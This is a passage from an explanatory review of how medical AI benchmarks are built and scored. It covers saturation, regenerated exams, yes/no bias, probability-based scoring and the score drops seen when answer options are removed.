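The closed questions may have been too easy, and the team leaves open whether harder or better-designed ones would have separated the models. MR-Bench suggests they could, because its five large general models ranged from 51% to 64% on fixed answers. Saturation, in which nearly every model gets nearly everything right, is still a serious problem for any test meant for years of use. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found that highly saturated benchmarks tend to separate models less well. MedQA's long record helps researchers look back at earlier models, but it also makes the test less useful for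 choosing between today's best ones.

### Repairing the format

One way to improve these tests is to keep the answer options but score them more strictly. On single content questions in EHRNote-ChatQA, GPT-5.4 got 98.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 97.9%. Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model got every answer about a patient right and identified the correct source for each one. GPT-5.4 scored 38% on that measure and Gemini 3 Flash 52%, so Gemini 3 Flash led by nearly 14 points after trailing by less than half a point on single questions.

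The stricter score requires a model to identify the sections of the notes that support its answer, which is useful because doctors have to be able to check an answer against the notes. But the correct source is the smallest set of sections that fully supports the answer, so one unnecessary section is enough to make a model fail the entire patient case. The reviewers had to correct about 5% of the source keys, compared with 1.3% of the content keys, and only one expert reviewed each patient's questions.

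Another fix is to replace the questions regularly, before models can learn them. Prem and colleagues built MedEvalArena, published in November 2026, to do this automatically. Six leading models of late 2025 each wrote difficult questions in the style of US specialty board exams, with five options and one best answer. The same six models then judged every question. A question entered the exam only if at least four models found it logically sound and at least four rated its medical accuracy at least 3 out of 5. Once each model had contributed 50 questions, all six took the 300-question exam.

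The questions appeared to be new, as a search of more than 206,000 public items found no copies or near-copies. The models' scores were still close, from 85.7% to 91.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 300 questions, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. The models differed much more at writing questions. The judges passed 95% of GPT-5.1's questions, compared with 46% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing valid questions may be a better test than answering them, although writing questions is even further from what a clinician does.

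The repair also reintroduces model judges, this time to approve the answer key. Four of the six judges were significantly more likely, by 17 to 33 percentage points, to give a question top marks for accuracy if they had answered it correctly themselves. On the 79 questions that all six judges gave top marks, the models averaged 98%. Stricter vetting may therefore remove hard questions along with bad ones.

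As a partial check, five physicians answered 90 of the questions between them and flagged 17 as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, who could consult the medical search tool OpenEvidence, agreed with the answer key on all 17. Physicians did not review the questions that the judges had rejected, so some of those may have been sound.

Regenerating an exam also weakens comparisons between years, which a fixed answer key made possible. If next year's models score 95% on next year's questions, either the models have improved or the questions are easier. To tell which, researchers would have to reuse some old questions, which the newer models may have learned, or keep this year's models running to take the new exam.

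## What a yes/no answer leaves out of a diagnosis

Yes/no questions leave less room for clinical judgment than any other fixed-answer format. In an example from *How do physicians decide to treat*, a doctor sees a patient with a sore throat. She has to estimate how likely a streptococcal infection is, then decide whether an antibiotic would do more good than harm. A yes or no answer includes neither her estimate nor her comparison of good and harm.

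### How likely is likely enough to treat?

In the 1970s, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how the probability of a disease should determine the decision to treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe their model, which has one disease, one treatment and no further test to order. That leaves four possible outcomes, each with a value, or utility:

- *U*₁: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment
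- *U*₂: the patient is healthy and gets the treatment
- *U*₃: the patient has the disease and goes untreated
- *U*₄: the patient is healthy and goes untreated

If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected value of treating is *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂, and the expected value of not treating is *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄. Let *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃ be the benefit of treating a sick patient, and *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂ the harm of treating a healthy one. The expected gain from treating is then

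*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

Treatment is worthwhile when this is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for *p* gives the treatment threshold,

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the harm is 1 unit and the benefit is 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%.

Suppose a model answers "no" to the question "Does this patient have the disease?" for two patients, one with a 2% probability of disease and one with a 45% probability. "No" is the better answer for both, because each is more likely to be healthy than sick, and each answer scores one point if the patient is healthy and none otherwise. But if treating a sick patient gains 9 units and treating a healthy one loses 1, the 45% patient should be treated, for an average gain of 3.5 units (0.45 × 9 − 0.55 × 1), and the 2% patient should not, because treatment would lose 0.8 units on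 average (0.02 × 9 − 0.98 × 1).

A model maximizes its accuracy by answering "yes" whenever the probability is above 50%. That cutoff matches the treatment threshold only when *B* and *H* happen to be equal.

Doctors often cannot put numbers on *B* and *H*. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) therefore start from the probability, *p*. They calculate that treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as treating a healthy one. In one of their cases, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Treating her would make sense only if an untreated infection were at least about 16 times as bad as needless antibiotics. They doubt that it is, so they would wait. For the two patients above, the ratios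 are 49 at 2% and 1.2 at 45%. A doctor can discuss these ratios with a patient, but cannot calculate them from a yes/no answer, because it leaves out the probability.

Two clinicians can also agree on the probability and still choose differently, because they weigh the two errors differently. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability and a recommendation in separate queries, then calculated the ratio of weights on the two errors that best explained each model's choices. The ratios varied widely between models. When a benchmark records only the recommendation, researchers cannot tell whether a model misjudged the probability or weighed the errors differently from whoever wrote the answer key.

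Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the threshold model counts some outcomes twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The model also leaves out testing. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a second threshold, so that a doctor withholds treatment at low probabilities, orders a test at intermediate ones and treats at high ones. The patient at 45% may well need a test before being given a drug.

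### Why a "yes" means less when the disease is rare

How likely a "yes" is to be right also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 90% of people with the disease (90% sensitivity) and "no" for 90% of people without it (90% specificity). On a balanced test of 1,000 patients, 500 have the disease. The model answers "yes" for 450 of them and for 50 of the other 500, so 90% of its "yes" answers are right.

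Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 2% have the disease, the model answers "yes" for 18 of the 20 who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 18 of its 116 "yes" answers are right, or about 15.5%. Its accuracy is still 90%, while a model that always answered "no" would score 98%.

A "yes" from this model raises the patient's probability of having the disease from 2% to 15.5%. That "yes" would be wrong more than five times in six, but it could still be a good reason to treat. If the benefit of treating someone who has the disease is nine times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, treatment is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%.

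Balanced tests can also give very different models the same score. A model with 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity scores 90% on a balanced test, and so does a model with 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, about 10% of the first model's "yes" answers would be right, compared with 62% of the second's.

### "Yes" at 55% and "yes" at 95%

Accuracy also ignores how sure the model was. The Brier score, which *ViSTA* (2026) uses for predictions of clinical outcomes, takes this into account. For each patient, the scorer subtracts the outcome *y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the predicted probability *p* and squares the result. The score is the average over *n* patients, and lower is better:

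Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

The table applies both this score and the treatment threshold to four patients, again with *B* = 9 and *H* = 1.

| Probability of disease | Yes/no answer | Average gain from treating | Brier penalty if the patient is sick | Brier penalty if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | −0.8 | 0.960 | 0.000 |
| 45% | No | 3.5 | 0.303 | 0.203 |
| 55% | Yes | 4.5 | 0.203 | 0.303 |
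| 95% | Yes | 8.5 | 0.003 | 0.903 |

If a patient is sick, "yes" at 55% and "yes" at 95% both earn full marks for accuracy, but the Brier penalty is much smaller at 95%. If the patient is healthy, the penalty is about three times as large at 95% as at 55%. In a large group of patients of whom 55% are sick, a model that gives each patient a 55% probability of being sick and one that gives each patient 95% are both 55% accurate. Their average Brier penalties are 0.248 and 0.408, and the second is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

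A model's probabilities can show how likely its answer is to be right, which the answer alone does not. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* includes Jev 1.13, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. On MedQA, when Jev gave its chosen letter a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, it was right on 34 of 65 questions, or 52%. When the probability was 0.9 or more, it was right on 862 of 877, or 98%. A doctor shown only the letters could not tell these groups apart. PubMedQA includes a "maybe" option, which can indicate doubt but not how much.

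### Paired questions about medical images

Yes/no items are common in tests of models that read medical images, and a model can score about 50% on a balanced set by always giving the same answer. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbMed, a benchmark designed to detect this strategy, with 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. It pairs most questions whose answer is "yes" with an adversarial question about something that is not in the image. For a brain scan with a growth in the right temporal lobe, one question places the growth there and its partner places it in the right thalamus. A model gets credit only if it answers "yes" to the true version and "no" to the false one.

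Someone flipping a coin would get 25% of such pairs right. Random guessing would score 32.1% on the whole benchmark, because some questions, such as whether a scan shows anything abnormal, have no partner. The team tested twelve models, including three commercial ones that were among the best of their time but are now old. The table shows results for five of the twelve.

| Model | Single questions right | Right when both answers must be correct | Same rule, findings only | Same rule, positions only |
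|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 55.6% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4V | 75.7% | 55.3% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 75.1% | 55.1% | 27.9% | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 68.4% | 40.2% | 21.9% | 11.7% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 55.8% | 19.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Pairing questions lowered the twelve models' scores by 27.8 points on average. Part of that drop is expected, because a model has to get both questions in a pair right. If GPT-4o got each question right 76.3% of the time, independently, it would get about 58% of pairs right, close to its actual 55.6%. The same rough calculation gives 31% for LLaVA-v1, but it got only 19.3%. On chest CT scans, LLaVA-v1 answered 48.5% of single questions about findings correctly but only 0.4% of the pairs, so it must have given the same answer to both questions nearly every time.

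This also explains how a model can do worse than chance. A model that strongly favors one word rarely gives different answers to the two questions, whereas a coin does so half the time. The commercial models were well above chance overall and fell to or below it only on the specialized questions about which disease a scan shows and where, which matter most for diagnosis. False "yes" answers made up 77% of Gemini Pro's mistakes on positions.

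Two medical reviewers checked a sample of 1,090 questions and found about 98% of them correct, so faulty questions probably explain little of the result. Writing before answering helped some models. LLaVA-Med-v1.5's score rose from 40.2% to 54.6% when it first described the image in its own words, though GPT-4o's fell by about 3.6 points.

### The same images with different prompts

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, April 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of formats. The team used the same 100 images for every prompt within a task. The four tasks were to find brain tumors, pneumonia, skin cancer and a type of breast cancer, and half the images in each showed the disease. The team tested two small general models, Gemma and LLaVA, and their medical versions, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med.

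Each image came with six questions. Four were yes/no, such as "Does this image contain pneumonia?", and two offered the options A and B in opposite orders. The models answered each question once in a single word and once freely, for 19,200 responses in all.

On pneumonia, MedGemma was right on 56% of images when option A was "Pneumonia" and on 75% when A was "No Pneumonia". It scored 72% on the plain yes/no question. Gemma scored 56% and 52% on the two lettered versions but only 15% on the plain yes/no question, because it gave no clear answer for 84 of the 100 images.

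LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% on all six pneumonia prompts. The published figures imply that it classified every image as negative for pneumonia when given lettered options and as positive when asked the plain yes/no question. The identical scores can look like consistent guessing, even though the model reversed its answer for all 100 images.

Allowing free answers mostly led the models to hedge or refuse. This table averages the results over all four diseases.

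| Model | Right, one word | Wrong, one word | No clear answer, one word | Right, free response | Wrong, free response | No clear answer, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45% | 34% | 22% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| MedGemma | 68% | 32% | 1% | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| LLaVA | 58% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 11% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Med | 52% | 48% | 0% | 47% | 42% | 11% |

These numbers give some support to forced choice. Per 100 images, the one-word rule gave MedGemma 32 more right answers and only 5 more wrong ones, so its answers without the rule seem to have understated its ability. For LLaVA, the rule added 41 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which is not much better than guessing, so a doctor might have preferred its hedged answers.

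McLaughlin and colleagues also asked the models to describe each image in detail, then had GPT-5.1 make the diagnosis from the description alone. This raised Gemma's F1 score for skin cancer by 23 points and improved the pneumonia results by about 10 points for the better models. The yes/no answers had left out some of what the models could detect in these images. The descriptions hardly helped with brain tumors, which the models already recognized fairly well, or with breast cancer, where they remained near chance. All four models have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

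### Two clinical studies with unmatched questions

Studies that use different questions for each format are harder to interpret. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, tested six chatbots on an international guideline for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They wrote 30 yes/no, 30 multiple-choice and 30 open questions, and asked every question daily for a week. The chatbots got 91% to 98% of the yes/no questions right, and 74% to 89% of their open answers were "high quality".

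This does not show that the open format made the task harder, because the two formats used different questions and different standards. A high-quality open answer had to follow the guideline completely. When the team gave partial credit for answers that omitted secondary details, open scores rose to between 92% and 97%, about the same as the yes/no scores.

The chatbots' ranking also changed with the format. Gemini 3 came last on both closed formats and first on open questions, while Kimi K1.5 came first on both closed formats and fifth on open questions. This may be because the formats measure different things, but the gap between 91% and 98% on yes/no questions is only about two questions out of 30, and repeating the same questions for seven days does not enlarge that sample.

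El-Masry, El-mezayen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 50 binary questions and 50 different multiple-choice questions about weight-loss surgery in *Performance of Large Language Models in Metabolic Bariatric Surgery*. Average accuracy was 69.1% on the binary questions and 62.0% on the multiple-choice questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.128). They suggest that the binary questions tested recall of facts while the multiple-choice questions needed more reasoning, so the two sets differed in content as well as format.

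Blind guessing scores an average of 50% on binary questions and 25% on questions with four options. A standard correction for guessing subtracts the chance score from the actual score, then divides by the difference between 100% and the chance score. If all the multiple-choice questions had four options, the corrected scores are 38% for binary questions and 49% for multiple choice, so the models did better on multiple choice, even though it looked like the harder format.

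### Leaning towards one word

A model may favor "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to the patient. The most careful studies of this bias are not medical, so they show that it exists but not how large it is in medicine.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first with two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no wording increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. GPT-4o gave 2,145 such answers out of 3,394, up from 1,265. Braun had expected the models to share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests. When he asked whether the models *disagreed*, four of the five still answered "no" more often than before, even though "no" now meant agreement, so they were leaning towards the word itself. He found no clear pattern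 in German or Polish.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several causes of this bias in 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question, which simply reversing the question would have missed.

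Medical image models can also strongly favor one answer. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, asked MedGemma-27B whether chest X-rays were free of abnormal findings, and it answered "no" for every one, including all the normal ones. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models answered "yes" to 48.7% of questions with the correct image but to only 30.4% when a black square replaced it, and that they were no less confident without the image.

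### When two answers are enough

Some clinical decisions end in one of two actions, such as giving an antibiotic or not giving it. *Rational decision making in medicine* notes that evidence lies on a continuum, but the decision is to act or not to act. This is a good argument for yes/no questions about what to do, but a weaker one for yes/no questions about whether a disease is present, because those have no threshold for action.

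A question can also supply the threshold. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) includes a two-option item about screening a patient for chronic kidney disease. In one version, the model must recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least a stated figure, which ranges from 5% to 33.3%. A "no" at the 5% threshold then means that the model puts the probability below 5%. Asking about the same patient at several thresholds would narrow down the model's probability.

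Researchers can correct for a model's bias towards one word in several ways. ProbMed pairs its questions so that answering "yes" to everything earns no credit. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, reports separate scores for questions with "yes" and "no" answers. Huang had models state their decisions in free text and used another model to classify them. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, so free text need not be hard to grade when the decision is binary.

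The probabilities behind a yes/no answer can be even more useful. Wienholt and colleagues took the probabilities that MedGemma-27B gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and divided the "yes" probability by the sum of the two. Normally the model answers "yes" when this score is above 0.5. Normal X-rays usually scored higher than abnormal ones, but nearly all the scores were far below 0.5. When the team lowered the cutoff to 0.005, which they chose using a separate set of images, the model correctly classified 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. The model could therefore distinguish many normal X-rays from abnormal ones, although its yes/no answers didn't show this.

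Changing the cutoff cannot make up for knowledge the model lacks. On a set of eye images, MedGemma-27B's scores separated the two groups no better than chance. The team chose each cutoff to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which ignores prevalence and the harms of each error, so a hospital would need to choose its own. Asking the model to write its probability as text worked less well than reading the word probabilities on five of the six datasets, and structured answers that ask for percentages may have the same problem.

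Probabilities can also show which answers a doctor should check. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90 on about three quarters of the multiple-choice exam questions, and 1.5% of those answers were wrong. A clinician could have checked the rest. But Jev was overconfident on 52 diagnostic case descriptions in the same specialty, so a cutoff that works on exam questions may not be safe for patients. The study also suggests adding an answer such as "not documented" or "other", which a plain yes/no item lacks.

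## What happens to scores when the answer options are removed

The most direct way to measure how much answer options help a model is to ask it the same questions with and without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models this way, using 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. The average score fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and all twelve models did significantly worse.

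The full study, from November 2026, covers fourteen models and 3,076 questions. The other 500 questions come from PubMedQA, where hiding the options changes little because the model still has to answer yes, no or maybe. The two extra models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 35B, were a check on the comparison of large and small models, and lost a similar 27.1 and 30.1 points.

### Current scores, with and without options

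The first four columns of scores are for ordinary multiple choice. The last three combine results from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. The falls in score are the study's figures, calculated before rounding.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets | Pooled, with options | Pooled, without | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 83.8% | 78.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
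| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 82.5% | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 |
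| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 77.2% | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 69.3% | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% | 63.0% | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 58.4% | 77.8% | 57.4% | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |

When the answer options are given, the best models score above the human experts' 87% on MedQA but not above their 90% on MedMCQA. The best score on PubMedQA is 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. The top four models' scores are too close to rank them on any of the four benchmarks.

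Some of the remaining errors probably come from problems with the answer key. On 107 of the 3,076 questions, none of the twelve models' answers matched the key, and on 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 keyed answers and judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, but no clinician has checked its judgments.

Removing the options also changed the models' ranking. MedGemma 27B dropped from fifth to eighth, while GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. Scores fell the most for the two MedGemma models, the only ones built for medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but on MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B's score fell by about the average amount.

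The models may also have reasoned less without the options. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode for multiple choice and averaged about 5,700 tokens per question, counting prompt and reply, but only about 530 without options. The three models whose scores fell most also had the largest drops in token use, roughly 90% each. The published totals don't separate prompts from replies, so it's unclear how much less each model reasoned. The published comparisons imply that turning off reasoning mode lowered Qwen 3.5 9B's multiple-choice score by only about 3 points, though the effect could be larger in free text.

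### Can models reconstruct a question from its options?

A model might do well on public exam questions because they were in its training data. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only a question's options and asked it to write the question. A model judge then decided whether the reconstructed question tested the same knowledge as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and models with higher exam scores generally reconstructed more questions (a correlation of 0.87).

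A model can often work out a question's topic from the answer options, so a successful reconstruction may not mean that it memorized the question. A doctor who saw only chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis might well guess that the question was about a sexually transmitted infection. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions, and both judged that 107 could have come from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a distinctive detail from an original question, but this is weak evidence against memorization because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details.

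In a second, stronger check, the models saw the first half of each of 180 questions and had to write the rest. Naming a question's source dataset should help a model that has memorized the question, but it made almost no difference. The overlap with the real ending averaged 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it.

Models scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with answer options and 14.5 without. But easier questions are probably also easier to reconstruct, and the link disappeared when the analysis compared different models on the same question. Most correct answers were to questions the models could not reconstruct. Memorization therefore seems to explain little of the high scores, although a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was new to the model. It also doesn't explain the fall in scores without options well, since a model that had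 memorized the answer itself, and not just its letter, could give it without seeing the options.

### Other tests of free-text answers

Older models lost even more. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreeMedQA, a set of free-text questions that each have a multiple-choice version. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39.43 points lower on the free-text versions, while people scored 22.29 points lower. Badly worded questions should lower people's scores too, so the human result makes it harder to attribute the models' whole 39-point loss to the questions.

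Singh and colleagues also hid the question text in gradually increasing amounts. When all of it was hidden, the models still scored an average of 6.7 points above chance at choosing the right option, and GPT-4o was right 37.34% of the time. Their free-text scores were near zero, as expected with no question to answer.

*ROUNDS* gave seven models 1,035 cases to diagnose. Accuracy fell from 76.9% with answer options to 57.0% without them. The drop ranged from 14.1 points on MedMCQA to 35.4 points on a public set of skin cases.

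*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026), a French dataset, seems to show the opposite. It contains 32,603 questions from material students use to prepare for the national medical exam. Of these, 17,017 have one correct option, 10,617 have several, and 4,969 ask for a short free-text answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 73.2% on the single-answer questions and 82.2 out of 100 on the free-text ones.

Those two numbers aren't comparable. The single-answer and open sets contain different questions, and Bazoge made the multiple-choice test sets harder by removing every question that any of three small models got right. Multiple-choice answers were also scored as simply right or wrong, whereas a model judge rated each open answer from 1 to 10, so an incomplete answer could earn most of the points.

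On the questions with several correct options, a model's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Under exact match, a model gets credit only if it picks every correct option and no others. The Hamming score, as MediQAl defines it, divides the number of correct options the model picked by the number of options that were either picked or correct. A model that picks A and C when the answer is A, C and D gets 0 under exact match and two thirds under Hamming. On these questions, o3 scored 55.1% under exact match and 79.7% under Hamming.

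Bazoge also observed that small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often responded to open questions by making up a list of options and answering with a letter from it. A judge can't give credit for "B" without seeing the list, so a model can lose marks in free text because of how it answers, even when the option it chose is correct.

### Blind guessing

The simplest explanation for the fall is that models can no longer score by luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score *p* is then

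*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

Solving for *k* gives the same correction for guessing as in the weight-loss surgery example, written in terms of the number of options:

*k* = (*mp* − 1)/(*m* − 1).

With four options and a score of 0.823, *k* is (3.292 − 1)/3, or about 0.764. Guessing would therefore explain about 6 of the 31 points that the models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study lost. The table shows the same correction for each benchmark.

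| Benchmark | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options | Fall left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 84.0% | 59.3% | 24.7 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 68.4% | 40.7% | 27.7 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 21.1 |
| All three | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% | 25.5 |

Guessing also explains why larger models had a bigger lead over smaller ones when the options were removed. Six companies each contributed a smaller and a larger model. The larger models led by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap widened in all six pairs. A model that knows less guesses on more questions, so it gains more from luck when options are given. With four options, blind guessing shrinks a gap in knowledge by a quarter, which would reduce a 13.4-point gap to almost exactly 10.1.

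Removing the options widens the gap between larger and smaller models in percentage points, but Nananukul and Kejriwal report that this widening also disappears on the odds scale. Using average scores, the larger models' odds of a right answer are about 2.0 times the smaller models' with options and about 1.7 times without. The narrower percentage-point gap on multiple choice is therefore no reason to think small models are better at exploiting the options.

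### Elimination and recognition

Models rarely guess at random. A model that can't name a disease may still know enough to rule out two of the four options, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. It may also recognize the right name in the list. In *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025) also mention the worry that single-best-answer questions reward medical students for partial knowledge.

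In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, models failed 49.1% of the questions without options. If the options never misled them on questions they could already answer, the models correctly answered 64% of those failed questions when given the options (31.3 divided by 49.1). Ruling out two of the four options and guessing between the other two would give about 50%. The corresponding rate for students in Sam's largest study, which used five options, was 42.7%. Models may therefore benefit more from seeing options than students do, but the comparison is loose because nobody had checked whether the models' questions made sense without them.

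Some of the help comes from the options themselves. GPT-4o picked the right option 37.34% of the time on FreeMedQA without knowing anything about the question. If that rate replaced the 25% in the guessing formula, the corrected score would be (0.823 − 0.373)/(1 − 0.373), or about 72%, and uninformed choices would account for nearly 11 of the 31 points. This is only an illustration, because it applies one old model's rate to twelve newer models.

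Ruling out wrong diagnoses takes medical knowledge, so the points a model earns by doing this have some value, even though it couldn't earn them without the list of answer options.

### Questions that need their options

Some questions break the cover-the-options rule because they have no single answer without the list. One MedMCQA question asks, "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The keyed answer is CRISPR, but zinc finger nucleases are also a gene-editing tool. Another question asks for "the true statement" about a lower baby molar, and many statements would be correct.

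When the answer options are removed from a question, a model that gives a medically correct but unlisted answer loses the point. This could affect many questions. When Mee and colleagues removed the options from 100 real licensing questions, physicians judged 29 of them too ambiguous to score.

Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report removing such questions. They used the full MedQA test set, a 1,000-question sample of MedMCQA and the available MedBullets questions. Other teams do screen out unsuitable questions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes turning MedQA into open questions to train a medical model. The developers dropped questions that needed a missing image or heart tracing, asked for an exception or the least likely option, or had an answer that nobody could determine from the question alone.

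*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) likewise converted only questions that could stand without their options. Even then, the medical experts who graded a sample of 1,200 answers excluded 167 because the question was unclear or invalid. The best of the 21 models lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Those figures combine free-text questions with three other changes, such as replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct", so they don't isolate the effect of removing options.

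*ROUNDS* comes closest to a controlled comparison because a question about a diagnosis usually makes sense without answer options. Two of its models also appear in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study.

| Model and benchmark | All questions (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | Diagnosis questions only (*ROUNDS*) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, MedMCQA | 79.7% to 38.3% (−41.4) | 87.9% to 74.1% (−13.8) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8% to 34.5% (−34.3) | 93.6% to 70.5% (−23.1) |
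| MedGemma 27B, MedQA | 92.0% to 56.1% (−35.9) | 75.3% to 64.2% (−11.1) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3% to 62.0% (−23.3) | 85.8% to 58.3% (−27.5) |

On MedMCQA, where many questions are a single line, both models lost much less when the test kept only the diagnosis questions. This is consistent with the idea that scores fall further when the test includes questions that can't be answered without the options. On MedQA, one model lost less and the other lost more, so something else must matter too, perhaps the prompts or the way *ROUNDS* revealed each case over several turns. The table is also evidence against the theory that medical training makes a model depend on options, since MedGemma 27B lost less than GPT-OSS 20B on both benchmarks in *ROUNDS*.

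### Near misses and strict judges

A free-text answer can be right but less specific than the answer key. Suppose the key is *Staphylococcus aureus* and the model answers "a staph infection". Given a list of four different bacteria, the model would have chosen the right one. Without the list, the grader has to decide whether the answer is close enough.

The judge in *ROUNDS* avoids some of this difficulty. It is given the original options, but not the correct answer, and picks the option that the model's answer describes. "A staph infection" would then match *Staphylococcus aureus*, provided no other option was a staphylococcus. This method may accept too many answers. Two physicians who reviewed 70 answers confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that the judge had accepted, and found that the judge rarely missed a valid one. The true fall in *ROUNDS* is therefore probably larger than 20 points.

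The Polish judge was also lenient, accepting 270 of 743 answers while the medical experts accepted 220. Their agreement, as Cohen's kappa, was 0.649, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some involved answers less specific than the key, and others involved a reasonable reading of the question that the examiner had not intended.

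Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their judge the answer key but not the other options. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 25 of the judge's acceptances and 25 of its rejections, and agreed with all but one acceptance. In that case, which the reviewer called borderline, the answer named DNA damage in general when the key specified breaks in both strands.

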